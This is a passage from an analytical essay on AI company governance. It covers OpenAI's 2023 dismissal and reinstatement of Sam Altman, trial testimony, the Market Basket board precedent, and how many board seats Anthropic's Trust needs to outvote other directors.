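The directors also considered a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that they discussed it with Dario and Daniela Amodei that weekend, and that Toner was the most supportive director, while he himself opposed it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach.

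### What the directors could not control

The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it needed other people's cooperation to run OpenAI without him.

| | What the directors could do by vote | What depended on others |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Dismiss Altman and appoint a successor | Whether executives and staff would work for the successor |
| Capital | Act without investors' consent | Whether investors would keep funding the company |
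| Computing power | Decide what OpenAI used it for | Whether Microsoft would also supply it to a rival team of former employees |

Microsoft's role in Altman's return is still in dispute. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement. He said Microsoft had asked the board for clarity and prepared to hire Altman and other staff if necessary. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that a lawyer for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and Microsoft, said Microsoft had been instrumental in bringing Altman back and choosing the new board. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Microsoft's readiness to hire OpenAI's staff allowed it to influence the outcome without demanding anything.

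Researchers who leave an AI developer can't train a large model on their own, but Microsoft could offer them computing power as well as salaries. This made the threat to leave OpenAI more credible, even without Microsoft cutting off OpenAI's own supply.

Staff had several reasons to sign the letter. Toner said in 2024 that people inside the company believed the only alternative to Altman's immediate return was the company's destruction. Some were about to make a lot of money by selling shares, while others cared about their colleagues and their work. She also said that many were afraid Altman would retaliate if he stayed in power. That claim is hard to test, since people who sign out of fear rarely admit it. Many others probably thought Altman was a good chief executive, and the board had given them little evidence that he wasn't.

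The directors disagreed about how much to sacrifice for the mission. By Sutskever's account, executives told the board that OpenAI's destruction would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replied that it could be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he didn't think the board was facing them.

Toner's position is coherent, because a nonprofit with a public mission shouldn't preserve its company regardless of the consequences. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, made a related point at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to Piedmont Exedra, she accepted that commercial AI products needed huge amounts of computing power but said the mission didn't necessarily need it. But if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have continued similar work there. The nonprofit's directors would have kept control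 of the company but had no say in that work.

Toner and McCauley have stood by their decision. In a May 2024 article for *The Economist*, quoted by Time (2024), they concluded that self-regulation by AI companies "will end up unenforceable" without external oversight, especially when the potential profits are immense. The failed dismissal is strong evidence that directors need more than votes when staff and suppliers take the other side, but one failure by an inexperienced board doesn't prove their broader claim about self-regulation.

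### Two accounts of the dismissal

Toner's explanation is that Altman had made it impossible for the board to oversee him. In the interview Transformer published, she said that the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that when she co-wrote a paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to get her off the board.

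Other people who worked with Altman have supported parts of this account. McCauley testified that the directors doubted whether they could trust what he told them. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Altman denied it at the trial. He said there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", and he criticised how the board had handled his removal. Some of Toner's examples are open to other readings. Taylor and Larry Summers, another of the new directors, pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Like Altman, Sutskever objected to Toner's paper. He thought it close to "obviously inappropriate"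 for a director to publish, and at one point he supported asking her to leave.

Taylor and Summers oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" and that its public statement had accurately described its reasons. But it also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

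WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. This finding, which Altman's supporters often cite, contradicts Toner less directly than they suggest. She complained that the directors couldn't tell how well the safety processes worked, whether or not any particular product was dangerous. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a board should not accept unreliable information from a chief executive or tolerate the release of a model without a required safety review, even if the model later proved safe.

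Outsiders can't check WilmerHale's reasoning because OpenAI published only the summary. The trial didn't settle the matter either, because the judge dismissed Musk's claims as too late. As The Conversation's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* points out, such a verdict leaves open whether the complaint was right.

### Secrecy and preparation

The accounts agree that the directors moved fast and told hardly anyone. WilmerHale found that they gave key stakeholders no advance notice, didn't investigate fully and gave Altman no chance to respond. They also didn't foresee that the dismissal would destabilise the company. Sutskever expected staff not to feel strongly either way. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

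Toner says the board acted in secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine it if he had suspected anything. She may well have been right, but a board that tells nobody can't recruit a committed successor, reassure the largest supplier of computing power or prepare an explanation for staff. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman but still tried to bring him back.

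A board can reduce this problem by suspending the chief executive first. The board of Market Basket, a US grocery chain, suspended its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, before dismissing him. Protests by staff and customers had helped to bring him back after an earlier dismissal in 2014. This time he responded to the suspension with a social media campaign run through intermediaries, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, but the board didn't give in.

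Demoulas challenged the board's actions in court and lost. In *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026), Delaware's Court of Chancery accepted that he was a good operator and that the directors hadn't acted because of problems with the business, but held that they could still dismiss him for resisting the board's oversight. Major stockholders, including Demoulas's sisters, supported Market Basket's directors, an advantage that OpenAI's directors lacked. A suspension at an AI developer could still provoke a walkout, but it would give the board time to question witnesses, and staff might be more willing to wait for the result of an inquiry than to accept an unexplained dismissal.

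### From trustees to directors

OpenAI's directors themselves voted to remove Sam Altman. If the trustees of Anthropic's Trust wanted to replace Dario Amodei, they would first have to persuade the directors they had elected. Those directors would then face the same pressure from staff and suppliers as OpenAI's did.

The directors can't simply do as the trustees ask, because they owe their duties to the company. Demoulas argued that Market Basket's directors had followed stockholders' wishes instead of using their own judgement. He lost on this point because the court found that they had reached their own rational conclusion in good faith. An Anthropic director who voted to dismiss Amodei on the trustees' instructions alone could face a similar accusation. Evidence would therefore be much more useful to the directors than instructions. If they considered it honestly, the business judgment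 rule would normally protect them whether they dismissed him or kept him.

A bigger problem is getting reliable information. Husch Blackwell, another law firm, notes in its lessons from the Market Basket dispute that executives are responsible for giving the board timely and accurate information. If they don't, the directors may not find out for years. Toner called the chief executive a board's "main conduit to the company". McCauley had liked OpenAI's structure because it was meant to resist pressure from investors, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. Trustees are even further from the company, because they depend partly on directors, who depend largely on executives. A misleading report can therefore reach the trustees with the apparent endorsement of directors they chose.

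At OpenAI, six independent directors who relied on Altman for information would have had the same trouble as three. Letting staff speak to directors without going through the chief executive helps more than adding seats, and Anthropic's channel for anonymous reports could serve this purpose if employees trust it. Two senior OpenAI executives shared their experiences with the independent directors only in the last weeks before Altman's dismissal, and Toner says the two later played down those experiences.

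Trustees who choose independent directors must also expect to lose some arguments with them. A director might accept all the trustees' evidence and still think that dismissing the chief executive would do more harm than keeping him. If the mission body fills only four of seven seats and the other three directors oppose the dismissal, one such disagreement is enough to block it.

### The arithmetic of a bare majority

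Suppose a mission body has elected four of seven directors, and each of those four independently has a 90% chance of supporting it on a contested vote. The other three directors always oppose it. A motion needs four votes, so the mission body wins only if all four of its directors support it. The probability of that is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

A party that elects five of the seven directors can lose one of their votes and still win. All five vote with it 59% of the time and exactly four do 33% of the time, so it wins about 92% of the time.

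| Chance that each mission director agrees | Success with four of seven seats | Success with five of seven seats |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 74% |
| 90% | 66% | 92% |
| 95% | 81% | 98% |

To win nine out of ten board votes with only four seats, the mission body would need directors who each agreed with it more than 97% of the time. Directors that loyal would hardly be exercising independent judgement. A fifth seat lets it choose directors who sometimes disagree with it. If one of the four seats is empty, as at Anthropic in October 2026, the mission body can't win without the vote of a director it didn't elect.

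The assumption that the other three directors always vote no is too pessimistic for most boards. If one of them could be persuaded half the time, the mission body's chance of winning a vote with four seats would rise from 66% to about 80%. A director like Yasmin Razavi, who represents neither the Trust nor management, could therefore be almost as useful to the Trust as a fifth seat.

Directors don't decide independently of each other either. They read the same reports, discuss them together and worry about the same threats of resignation. If the four always reached the same conclusion, the mission body would prevail 90% of the time, and a fifth director who always agreed with them would not improve its chances. This agreement helps the mission body on ordinary questions. In a crisis like OpenAI's, though, it could lose several votes at once, because all of its directors would receive the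 same letter from employees on the same day.

### Business leaders or safety specialists

Critics of Anthropic's Trust think it has chosen the wrong kind of directors, because all four so far built their reputations in business rather than AI safety.

OpenAI's new board attracted the same criticism. Campbell testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience. In his 2024 legal complaint, quoted by Fortune (2024), Musk said that the new directors knew more about profitable companies and politics than about AI ethics and governance. Musk runs a competitor and was suing OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge, but his description of their backgrounds was largely accurate.

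The case for specialists is strongest when the board has to judge a technical claim. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement as basing its business plan on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. He also thinks the filing plays down how dangerous this could be. A director who can't assess that criticism has to rely on experts, and most of the experts readily available to the board work for Anthropic. A specialist would be more likely to notice that a safety test was too easy or that a risk report left out an important possibility.

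Anthropic and the Trust describe a director's job differently. When Narasimhan joined in April 2026, Trust chair Neil Buddy Shah said the Trust's role was to appoint directors who would make sure the company balanced its commitment to stockholders with its mission. According to Anthropic, he praised Narasimhan's record of handling scientific breakthroughs responsibly. On this view, a director mainly needs good general judgement and enough independence to refuse the chief executive. Someone who runs or has run a large company doesn't need Anthropic's approval for their career, and the board can hire technical advisers.

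The events of November 2023 support much of this reply. OpenAI's board included one of the world's best-known AI scientists and a specialist in AI governance, but it lacked experience of questioning witnesses, lining up a successor and explaining a dismissal to hundreds of frightened employees. Hastings or Liddell would probably have handled those tasks better.

Specialists may also be less independent than they look, because the field is small and many of the best-qualified candidates have worked for an AI developer or received money from the same few funders. At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's association with Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Nothing in his answers suggested that this affected Toner's vote, but directors with such ties are easier to discredit in a dispute.

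Still, that is not a reason for all four directors to have similar backgrounds. Experienced executives know how to dismiss a chief executive, but they may not recognise a technical reason for doing so. One technical specialist could explain the evidence to the others and tell them which questions to ask management, and the others would supply the experience that OpenAI's board lacked. If Kreps's seat is still empty, the Trust could appoint a specialist without removing anyone.
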